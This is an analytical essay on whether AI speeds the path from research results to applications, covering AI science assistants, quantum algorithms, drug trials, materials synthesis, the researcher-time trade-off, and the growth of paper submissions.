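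Google's Co-Scientist, described in Nature the same week, also generates, criticises and ranks proposals. The user states a research goal in ordinary language and can step in at any point. In one test, the goal was to find an existing drug for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells, and to suggest concentrations at which to test it. The suggestions included binimetinib and pacritinib, which already had supporting laboratory evidence, and the arthritis drug leflunomide, which was new for this cancer.

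Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the journal's press release on both systems, says that the suggested leukaemia treatments showed potential benefit in cell lines, which are cancer cells grown continuously in the laboratory. Co-Scientist's developers say the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. Many substances that harm cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

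Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both teams presented only biological data and "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a given drug will work for a given disease. Drug repurposing is probably the easiest kind of search for new uses of existing results, because the list of existing drugs is finite, many have safety records, and a test on cells is quick and cheap. Matching a mathematical method to a problem in another field has none of these advantages.

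### Quantum algorithms without problems

Quantum computers would use quantum effects to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Theorists have found many abstract problems with such speedups. Finding practical problems that fit these speedups has proved much harder, except in codebreaking and the simulation of molecules and materials. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), by Google's quantum computing team, describes this as a distinct bottleneck. Babbush (2025), in *The road to useful quantum computing applications*, adds that nobody had yet run a complete quantum application with a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence, partly because the machines were still too small.

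The best-known example is an algorithm for systems of linear equations, $Ax=b$, which turn up everywhere in engineering and statistics. With $N$ unknowns, an ordinary computer has to do at least enough work to read in $N$ numbers. The quantum algorithm can take a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\log N$, which for a million unknowns means a power of about 20. But it does so only under these conditions:

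- The computer can load $b$ in a similarly small number of steps.
- The matrix $A$ consists mostly of zeros.
- Small errors in $b$ don't cause large errors in $x$. Technically, the condition number of $A$ also grows no faster than a power of $\log N$.
- The user doesn't need the whole of $x$, because the algorithm only gives samples of its entries, with large entries turning up more often.

The quantum computer's advantage disappears if an engineer has to load a million separate measurements or needs every entry of the answer. The original paper has over 4,000 citations, but Google's team knew of no promising real-world case in which the speedup was more than quadratic. The team used that threshold because a quadratic speedup, which turns $N$ steps into $\sqrt N$, will often be too small to make up for the extra computation needed to correct errors in a quantum computer.

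Google's team recommends starting from a known quantum algorithm and looking for problems that fit it or, in Swanson's terms, starting from A and looking for C. They say that asking a quantum specialist to solve a company's most important problem rarely works, because quantum speedups need such unusual mathematical structure. But finding a match requires someone who knows both the algorithm and the field where it might be used, and few quantum theorists know much about epidemiology or genomics.

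The team thinks an LLM could help here by searching other fields for problems with the right structure, even if people there describe them in different words. The team reports "early success" with an internal tool based on Gemini, but outsiders can't judge that success without seeing the matches. Eight months later, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), also from Google, still described AI matching as something that "could be incredibly fruitful".

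Tomašev and colleagues also explain why a promising match is so hard to check. There is no simple test comparable to trying a drug on cells. A quantum advantage can disappear for different reasons in different problems, such as the time needed to load data or the condition number, and finding the reason takes an expert in the application working with an expert in quantum algorithms. Even then, a better ordinary algorithm may later remove the advantage.

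In October 2026 a group from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several universities published a reference meant to make this easier, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). It describes each abstract problem along with possible areas of use and the exact conditions under which a quantum computer should outperform an ordinary one. The group wrote it for specialists in other fields who know no quantum computing. It deliberately covers only the first two of three steps towards an application. For molecules, those two steps are discovering a simulation algorithm and identifying molecules that ordinary computers can't handle. The third is finding, among those molecules, some whose simulation would answer an open question in chemistry or help develop a technology. A list of explicit conditions would also give an LLM something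 more definite to check candidates against than the phrase "quantum speedup".

Some uses of a result can't be found by searching because they don't exist yet. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* cites the fast Fourier transform, now central to computing, which Carl Friedrich Gauss discovered in 1805 but which had little use until digital computers arrived.

### A pattern with no known function

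In September 2026 Anthropic announced what it called the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory. About 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the agents flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic said that nobody had catalogued the pattern before, and it compared the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

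The comparison with CRISPR is useful, though perhaps not in the way Anthropic meant. Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in bacteria in 1987. Experiments first showed in 2007 that the repeats belong to an immune system against viruses, and it took another five years to turn that system into a gene-editing tool. One biologist made the same point about the new pattern in a widely shared post, arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. As of early October nobody knew what this one does, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Until someone finds out, it can't be put to use, however cheaply the agents found it. It may still turn out to be valuable, and it adds to the list of things worth testing.

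The second dispute was about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the pattern was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had discussed with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

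Both sides could be right, since two groups that search the same public databases for similar things may well find the same pattern. But outsiders can't check whether that happened. When GPT-5 reproduced Noga Alon's proof without naming him, a second search found his paper because he had posted it, but no search could have found Mestre's work. Mestre has stopped using Claude. If many researchers do the same, AI will become less useful for finding applications, since it works best when people tell it about their unpublished problems and methods.

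### Does AI widen the search or narrow it?

If AI systems mostly suggest matches close to what people already study, researchers may keep missing the kind of link Swanson found, between groups of papers that don't cite each other. The most detailed evidence that AI narrows the focus of research comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to sort 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences into those that used AI and those that didn't. Measured against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

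Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement among scientists, which suggests that people building on AI research pay less attention to one another's work. Their explanation is that AI research gathers where there is already plenty of data, because the tools work best there.

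The figures for individual scientists almost certainly overstate how much AI helped them, since ambitious and well-funded scientists are probably quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is harder to dismiss, but it's small. It's also measured for a given number of papers, so if AI users publish three times as many, science as a whole might cover more ground. The study's papers go back decades, and the typical AI tool in them learns patterns from one large dataset, such as images or protein sequences, rather than suggesting uses for old results. Such tools pull research towards problems with big datasets, but an LLM that reads papers doesn't need that kind of data on the particular problem.

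For LLMs themselves, the best evidence so far points the other way. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) finds that using them diversifies the earlier work that researchers come across. Reading more widely could help researchers spot a distant match, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Some users worry about the opposite effect. In *On Using LLMs in Research*, a researcher who blogs as antble (2026) finds LLMs good at following the centre of a topic but less reliable at the edges, where the neglected ideas and strange exceptions are. This is one person's impression, but the way Robin ranks its candidates gives some reason to expect it, because a judge that rewards well-supported arguments will favour drugs and mechanisms that many people have studied.

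Developers could use Swanson's criterion to measure the distance between the two groups of papers behind a suggested match, by counting how often the groups already cite each other. The papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would have come out as very distant. Those on ripasudil and macular degeneration would probably look close, because researchers had already proposed the same class of drug for other diseases of the retina.

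## Would cheaper detailed work lead to more applications?

A researcher who saves a month on a proof can use it to make the result easier to apply, or to start another paper. The first choice does more for applications, because an engineer needs the awkward cases, the error bounds and working code as well as the main theorem. Even with all of that, someone has to build the product, test it and get permission to sell it. Faster desk work will probably lead to more applications, but far fewer than the time saved would suggest.

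### What researchers do with the time they save

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models*, analyse this choice using a theory from ecology. An animal feeding in a berry patch does best to leave once the patch yields less food per minute than the animal can expect elsewhere, so it should leave sooner if the next patch is close. Researchers can treat projects the same way.

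In their model, each project starts with a discovery phase of length $s$, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at preliminary data. The researcher then learns the project's potential value, $v$, and either drops or develops the project. Development takes a fixed amount of required work, $a$, such as drawing figures and submitting the manuscript, plus as much optional work, $b$, as the researcher chooses. Optional work includes generalising a theorem, checking how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions, and ruling out counterexamples, so it covers most of technical elaboration. This work brings the paper closer to its full value, but each extra day adds less than the day before.

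The researcher wants as much value as possible per unit of time over many projects. Write $V$ for the value of a project drawn at random, $\tau(V)$ for the development time it gets (zero if the researcher drops it), and $u$ for the fraction of its full value reached in that time. The quantity to maximise is

$$\lambda=\frac{E[V\,u(\tau(V))]}{s+E[\tau(V)]},$$

the average value per project divided by the average time per project. At its maximum, $\lambda$ is also what an hour is worth if the researcher spends it on other projects. So it pays to stop improving a paper once another hour would add less than $\lambda$. AI raises $\lambda$ whichever phase it speeds up, and every hour of polishing then costs more in missed opportunities.

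Duede and colleagues prove their results for a general class of curves with diminishing returns, but numbers make the results easier to see. Suppose all projects have the same value, so the researcher never drops one, and $b$ months of optional work bring a paper to a fraction $1-e^{-b}$ of its full value. One month gets it to 63%, two months to 86% and three to 95%. The best $b$ maximises

$$\frac{1-e^{-b}}{s+a+b},\qquad\text{which requires}\qquad e^{b}=1+s+a+b .$$

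If discovery and required work together take two months, the best $b$ is about 1.51 months of optional work, and papers come out 78% complete. If AI halves the two months to one, the best $b$ falls to 1.15 months and completeness falls to 68%. The researcher publishes 63% more papers, and their total value rises by 43%.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Optional work per paper | Completeness | Papers a year | Total value a year |
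|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.51 months | 78% | 3.4 | (baseline) |
| Discovery and required work | 1.15 months | 68% | 5.6 | +43% |
| Optional work | 0.97 months | 86% | 4.0 | +30% |
| Everything | 0.75 months | 78% | 6.8 | +100% |

If AI doubles the speed of the optional work alone, completeness rises to 86%, even though the researcher spends only about a month on that work instead of a month and a half. If AI doubles the speed of everything, the researcher does the same work in half the time and completeness doesn't change. In this simplified case, completeness rises when AI speeds up optional work by a larger factor than the rest, and falls when the factor is smaller. Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs push researchers "to do more, less well". That holds where AI mainly helps people find projects and write them up.

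When projects differ in value, faster discovery and faster required work have opposite effects on what gets published. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and discovery and required work take a month each. With the same curve as before, the best policy is to drop the bottom 42% of projects. Halving the discovery time raises that to 53%, because looking for a better project takes less time. Halving the required work instead lowers it to 35%, because a mediocre project takes less time to write up.

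GPT-5 Pro took less than an hour each to extend the gradient-descent theorem and to derive the cosmic-string formula for odd $n$. Both were optional work, which suggests that AI may speed up the optional phase most and so lead to more complete papers. But somebody has to check such answers, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. A journal may well accept a paper without this checking, so the checking is optional too, and a researcher with a promising next project has a reason to skip it.

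Duede and colleagues leave this problem out on purpose. They assume that LLMs save time without adding errors and cost almost nothing, because they want to know what would happen if the enthusiasts were right about the tools. They also assume that universities and journals go on rewarding the same things. They think this is reasonable for the short term, since individual researchers change their habits faster than institutions change their policies.

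Two other simplifications matter more for applications. First, two half-finished papers in the model are worth as much as one finished paper on an equally good project, but an engineer who needs the error bound may get nothing from a paper that leaves it out. If a use required papers to be at least 75% complete, the researcher in the example would go from 3.4 usable papers a year to none, despite publishing 63% more. The second simplification works in the opposite direction, because nobody in the model finishes anyone else's work. In practice, an engineer with an LLM might work out the missing cases, and that is also getting easier.

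AI may also change which questions researchers pick. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. When AI has limited or moderate ability, researchers favour incremental work in well-understood areas, and they turn to more novel research only when AI is very capable. Incremental work isn't necessarily worse. In Gans's models, modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, while very capable AI can slow growth because researchers who explore widely leave knowledge thinly spread. Someone who wants to apply research might well prefer one thoroughly studied area to a few bold results far apart.

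### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose researchers do finish the detailed work. If desk work takes up a fraction $f$ of the time between a theoretical result and its use, and AI makes desk work $k$ times faster, the whole path gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If desk work is 30% of the path and becomes ten times faster, the whole path speeds up by a factor of $1/(0.7+0.03)$, or about 1.37. A ten-year path would then take 7.3 years. If desk work took no time, the factor would be only 1.43. Halving the other 70% of the path, with no help from AI on the desk work, would give 1.54.

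The 30% is just an illustration, and the true share varies a lot. It was tiny for Hounsfield's CT scanner, but it may be most of the path for an algorithm that a software company can add to its product the same afternoon.

The formula only gives the time one result takes to reach use. The number of results that reach use each year could rise a lot even if each takes as long as before, provided the later stages can handle more. For example, a software company can usually try out ten more algorithms, but a hospital can't easily run ten more clinical trials.

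### Drugs: faster to find, slow to test

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical times for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. Phase 1, which tests safety and dosage in a small group, took 2.3 years. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works in patients, took 3.6 years. Phase 3, which compares the drug with existing treatment in a large group, took 3.3 years, and regulatory review took another 1.3 years. The total was about 10.5 years from the start of human testing.

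Companies say they have sped up the stage before that. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Novartis's head of biomedical research as saying that the average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three four-week rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight eight-week rounds, which cuts the total from 64 weeks to about 12. These are the companies' own figures, with no comparison group, but the reductions are large enough that some of the effect is probably real.

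Saving 18 months on discovery makes the whole path only about 1.13 times faster. Novartis used to take three years for discovery, and adding the later 10.5 years gives 13.5 years, leaving out the safety studies between the two stages. The saving brings that down to 12 years. Even if discovery took no time, a drug would still need 10.5 years.

More candidates could still mean more medicines, if enough of them got through the trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the rough pass rates published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25% to 30% for phase 3. At those rates, of every 100 drugs that enter trials, 70 reach phase 2, about 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass all three phases. To double that number by doubling the candidates, companies would have to pay for twice as many trials and find twice as many patients.

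Some evidence suggests that this hasn't been happening. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* shows the number of drugs in development doubling while US approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio is a drug developer that bets on faster trials, so it has an interest in blaming the trials, although its numbers come from an industry database and the FDA. Timing also explains part of the gap, since many of the newer drugs won't have had time to reach approval. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, makes the argument by analogy with seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a driver with a faster car gets through no sooner. He reports that Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who describes himself as a believer in AI, has reached a similar conclusion and expects a glut of candidates to make the industry less productive.

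AI-enabled drugs still have a short record in clinical trials. Researchers counted 129 candidates in trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who worked on the count, told Reuters that he expects the number to rise sharply over the next few years but doesn't think the drugs will win approval any quicker. As of October 2026, the FDA had fully approved no drug discovered or designed with AI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because the company that discovered it used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

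### Can the later stages get faster too?

The optimists' best reply is that AI can produce better drug candidates as well as more of them, and better candidates save time and money in trials. If the phase 2 pass rate rose from 33% to 50% and nothing else changed, the same 100 drugs would yield nearly ten successes instead of six or seven, a gain that faster discovery alone could not produce.

So far the evidence that AI improves pass rates is mixed. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, the few AI drugs to reach trials have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but the advantage might not last in later testing. That would make sense, because phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, which depends on its chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether the biological theory behind it was right. One setback Bilodeau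 mentions is that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified with AI, never got past an early trial.

A strong drug candidate can also go through trials faster. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, a US route for serious diseases that relies on earlier signs of benefit, tend to finish clinical development about three years sooner than others. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that, among drugs for rare diseases, the median time in the clinic was 7.2 years for those in the FDA's programmes for promising treatments and 8.2 years for the rest. One cancer drug, adagrasib, took only 2.9 years.

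Taking three years off the trials and 18 months off discovery would cut the 13.5-year path to nine, with two-thirds of the saving coming from the trials. But regulators offer these faster routes to drugs that already look promising, often for diseases with few treatments, so the figures can't show that AI will supply such drugs.

Urgency can shorten development even more. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, which covers ten years of European registrations, reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. Two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months. The slowest medicine, the antibiotic oritavancin, took 223 months, partly because its manufacturing process had to change several times. Pandemic conditions were unusual because governments paid, companies overlapped stages that they usually run one after another, and there was no shortage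 of infected people. Still, the vaccines show that biology doesn't require most of the usual seven years.

AI may already be shortening some trials. Sanofi told Reuters that it saved at least a year on an asthma drug, lunsekimig, because an AI-based approach let it skip a study to choose the dose. This is only one drug so far, and the saving is Sanofi's own estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that trials and experiments will still take time but that AI can substantially accelerate them. If savings like Sanofi's became common, trials would delay new applications less.

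Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat the bottlenecks as serious but not permanent. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). The main example in the 2026 essay is clinical trials, and the three agree that trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back. They complain that the conversation usually ends there, when this should be a "starting point" for asking why trials are slow, what stops companies from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could work differently.

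That fits the arithmetic, in which a modest improvement to the later stages helps more than a huge one to the desk work. It also means that AI's effect on applications depends partly on decisions that have little to do with AI, such as what evidence a regulator will accept. People who expect superhuman AI soon might answer that it will get round such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and think it ignores how organisations and rules work. The drug figures can't settle that dispute, because the drugs in them were developed with weaker AI or none.

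### Materials: a long list and a small furnace

Materials science has an even larger gap between what can be predicted by computer and what laboratories can make. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), Google DeepMind's GNoME model predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them theoretically stable. A compound counts as stable if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall proportions of elements. Otherwise it should break down into the lower-energy mixture. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but real crystals are not made under those conditions.

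Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases, each listing on the order of 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable. Every target contained three elements and, according to the databases, was on or close to the line between stable and unstable. The physicists melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and used X-rays to see what had formed.

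Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound of the right composition, in the predicted structure or a near relative of it. Three of those eight were already in the literature. Of the other five, three were compounds that nobody had reported in any form. In ten of the failures, atoms of different elements mixed, or may have mixed, on sites where the prediction kept them apart. X-rays can't always show whether they did. Eleven targets separated into several compounds, and the rest formed something else or something the team couldn't identify.

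Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. The team had also chosen three targets because a model predicted that they would be superconductors. Two didn't form, and the third was a known compound.

In an earlier, larger test, Szymanski and colleagues reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds with the atoms mixed up, and others had already reported most of the rest. In a correction, Szymanski and colleagues changed the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" meant new to their prediction system. They had also counted partly disordered versions as successes.

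Better desk work can help here too. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their 34 targets passed three simple tests: the target was below the stability line in one particular database, a model gave it less than a 20% chance of disorder, and its structure held together when the atoms vibrated. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. These tests need no new calculations that take a lot of computing. However, the team picked the tests after seeing the results, so the tests will probably do less well on new compounds.

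Specialist knowledge seems to work at least as well. Gautier and colleagues, who kept to a single well-understood chemical family, made 15 of their 16 predicted compounds. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a score for how likely a laboratory is to succeed, and made seven of 16 targets in three days. That is quick, but Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that six of the seven had already been reported. At 16 targets every three days, a single laboratory would need almost 200 years to try all of GNoME's 380,000 stable candidates, so it matters a great deal which ones it chooses.

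After choosing a compound, chemists also need a recipe for making it. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes finding a recipe as a common bottleneck, because chemists have no unified theory of how to make materials and rely largely on trial and error. Machine learning has had very limited success at predicting recipes, and there is little data to train on. A new compound may also turn out to have no use after it is made. Di Gianluca and colleagues' three new compounds have no demonstrated use so far.

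The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has asked for the withdrawal of a widely discussed study that seemed to measure the whole chain, from an AI tool to finished products. The study, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, was a November 2024 working paper by an MIT PhD student. It reported large gains in new materials, patents and products at a company that had given its scientists an AI tool. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. The reported gains can't count as evidence for the optimistic view, and the paper's unreliability isn't evidence against it.

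## How fast is the number of papers growing, and how much of the growth is due to AI?

Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The big journal publishers are also receiving many more papers than they did a year or two ago. AI is probably the main reason for the recent acceleration, but its share of the growth is uncertain. The most detailed study covers papers only up to June 2024, and its best-known figures are probably too high.

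### The counts

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own figures in Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the old rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026, so the actual number was 63% higher. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports another record of 42,152 in October, even though arXiv had just limited each person to two submissions a month.

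闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the other categories roughly doubled. So part of the increase comes from more papers about AI, whether or not AI helped write them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors for a large number of low-quality papers, in a statement that Gault (2026) quotes in 404 Media. If that group were responsible for most of the growth, the two-paper limit should have reduced October's total, though co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit.

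Journal publishers have seen smaller rises. Elsevier received 4.2 million papers in 2025 and published 795,000, according to its page *Strengthening confidence through trusted quality*. Its submissions rose by more than 20% and its published articles by 10%, according to MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, which covers Elsevier's parent company. That implies about 3.5 million submissions in 2024. Springer Nature's submissions rose from 2.3 million in 2024, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*, to 3.1 million in 2025, according to the company's press release, *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026). Its published research articles rose by only about 12%, to 539,000. Submissions to MDPI, whose journals are free to read, grew by 12%, to 669,000, according to Research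 Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*.

Journals that use ScholarOne, a widely used system for handling submissions, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Josh Dahl, who runs it at the company Silverchair. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the first quarter of 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl says this could be honest growth, as researchers in expanding fields find new places to publish, or it could be low-effort, AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them out.

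Some of the gap between small and large journals may come from how Dahl grouped them. A journal that averages 15 submissions a quarter will fall below 15 nearly half the time by chance, and in those quarters it averages about 11.7. A year later, back at its average, it would seem to have grown 28% with no real change. This effect probably explains only a small part of an 81% rise.

Growth in a single quarter can also be a poor guide to the full year. ScholarOne's submissions rose 17% in the first quarter of 2025, but Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that they rose only 7% over the whole year, to 3.86 million. If both figures cover the same journals, submissions grew only about 4% over the other nine months, so the 33% may also shrink over a full year.

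Submissions can rise even if authors write no more papers, because a rejected paper counts again at the next journal. If every author kept resubmitting until some journal accepted, a fall in the acceptance rate from 30% to 25% would raise submissions by 20% with the same number of papers. Elsevier and Springer Nature both published a smaller share of the submissions they received in 2025 than in 2024, so some of the growth in their submissions probably comes from resubmitted manuscripts.

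### Growth that began before ChatGPT

The number of published articles was growing long before LLMs. Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026) cites a study by Hanson and colleagues, who counted 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of 47%. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Jisc and Elsevier's *Drivers of Article Growth* reports an increase from about 500,000 articles in 1975 to over four million in 2025, or about 4.2% a year. Over the last decade, the rate was 5.1% a year.

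Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, and Elsevier found that article numbers closely follow research spending and the number of researchers. Low- and middle-income countries, including China and India, produced 11% of articles in 1995 and 54% in 2025. Any two things that grow steadily for decades will look closely related, and Elsevier has a commercial interest in presenting growth as healthy. Still, it makes sense that more scientists write more papers, though the two organisations don't think this explains all of the growth. Jisc (2026) reports no clear evidence that the growth is driven by open access, where articles are free to read and authors often pay a fee.

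People disagree about whether the number of published papers has grown faster since ChatGPT. Reviewer3, which sells an AI reviewing tool, counted articles in OpenAlex, an open database, and found growth of 11.9% in 2025, the highest since 2002. Jisc and Elsevier, using Elsevier's database, Scopus, describe the pace of growth as broadly consistent. OpenAlex lists over seven million articles for 2025 and Scopus just over four million, so the extra growth may be mostly in journals that Scopus leaves out.

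Career pressure is another cause. Many universities promote people for publishing, and some pay a bonus for each paper. Paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers, serve people who need publications and can't or won't write them. All this existed before LLMs, so on its own it can't easily explain a sudden jump, but AI makes it much easier to act on the pressure. Dahl points out that hiring a paper mill means finding a seller, paying and knowingly doing something wrong, whereas someone who drafts a paper with AI can think of it as help with the writing. If AI and career pressure strengthen each other, there's no clear way to divide the extra papers between them.

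### A study of 2.1 million preprints

The most thorough attempt to measure AI's effect on output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

They had no record of who used an LLM, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. For each new abstract, a method of this kind estimates the share $\alpha$ of LLM-written text as the value that makes the abstract's sentences most probable:

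$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\sum_{s}\log\big[(1-\alpha)\,P(s)+\alpha\,Q(s)\big],$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of sentence $s$ given human word frequencies and $Q(s)$ its probability given GPT-3.5's. If $\hat\alpha$ is above a threshold, the detector flags the paper. An author counts as an LLM user from the month of their first flagged paper.

Kusumegi and colleagues then ran an event study that compared authors' monthly output before and after the month of their first flagged paper with that of similar authors who had no flagged paper. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't inflate the result. Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

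The gains were larger for people who probably find it harder to write in English. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the gains ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but this pattern is what one would expect if the LLMs of the time mainly saved people writing time.

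The study also found that complex writing no longer suggests good research. The Flesch reading-ease score of a text is

$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and Kusumegi and colleagues reversed its sign to measure complexity. Among papers that the detector didn't flag, the more complex ones were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among flagged papers, the more complex ones were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. One possible reason is that complexity in a flagged paper partly reflects how much of the text the LLM wrote. Either way, an editor who uses polished prose as a quality signal will now often be wrong.

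Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what people read after Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, people who then reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Researchers who used LLMs changed what they cited in the same direction. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. These changes are small, and the new Bing may have attracted different people, but the results don't support the fear that LLMs send everyone to the same famous papers.

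### Does the first flagged paper create the jump?

The 36% has a problem, which Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, set out in May 2026. Imagine a useless detector that flags papers at random, each with probability $p$. An author who submits $n$ papers in a month gets at least one flag with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each paper independently has a $p=0.15$ chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 15% in a month with one paper and 48% in a month with four. An author's first flag therefore tends to come in a month with many papers. The event study uses the month before the first flag as its baseline, and that month tends to have few papers because, by definition, none of them was flagged.

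In a simple case, where an author's output varies randomly around a constant average $\mu$ (a Poisson distribution), the baseline month averages $\mu(1-p)$ papers and later months average $\mu$. Output then appears to rise by a factor of $1/(1-p)$ and stay there. With $p=0.2$, an author who has changed nothing appears to have increased their output by 25%.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and found a gain of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with rules that can't detect LLM use. Flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave an average gain of about 45%, and flagging 20% of papers at random gave 36%, the same as the published figure. They also ran their version of the detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and still found a gain of about 12%. They conclude that the event study would show a jump whether or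 not LLMs had an effect, which leaves open whether they did.

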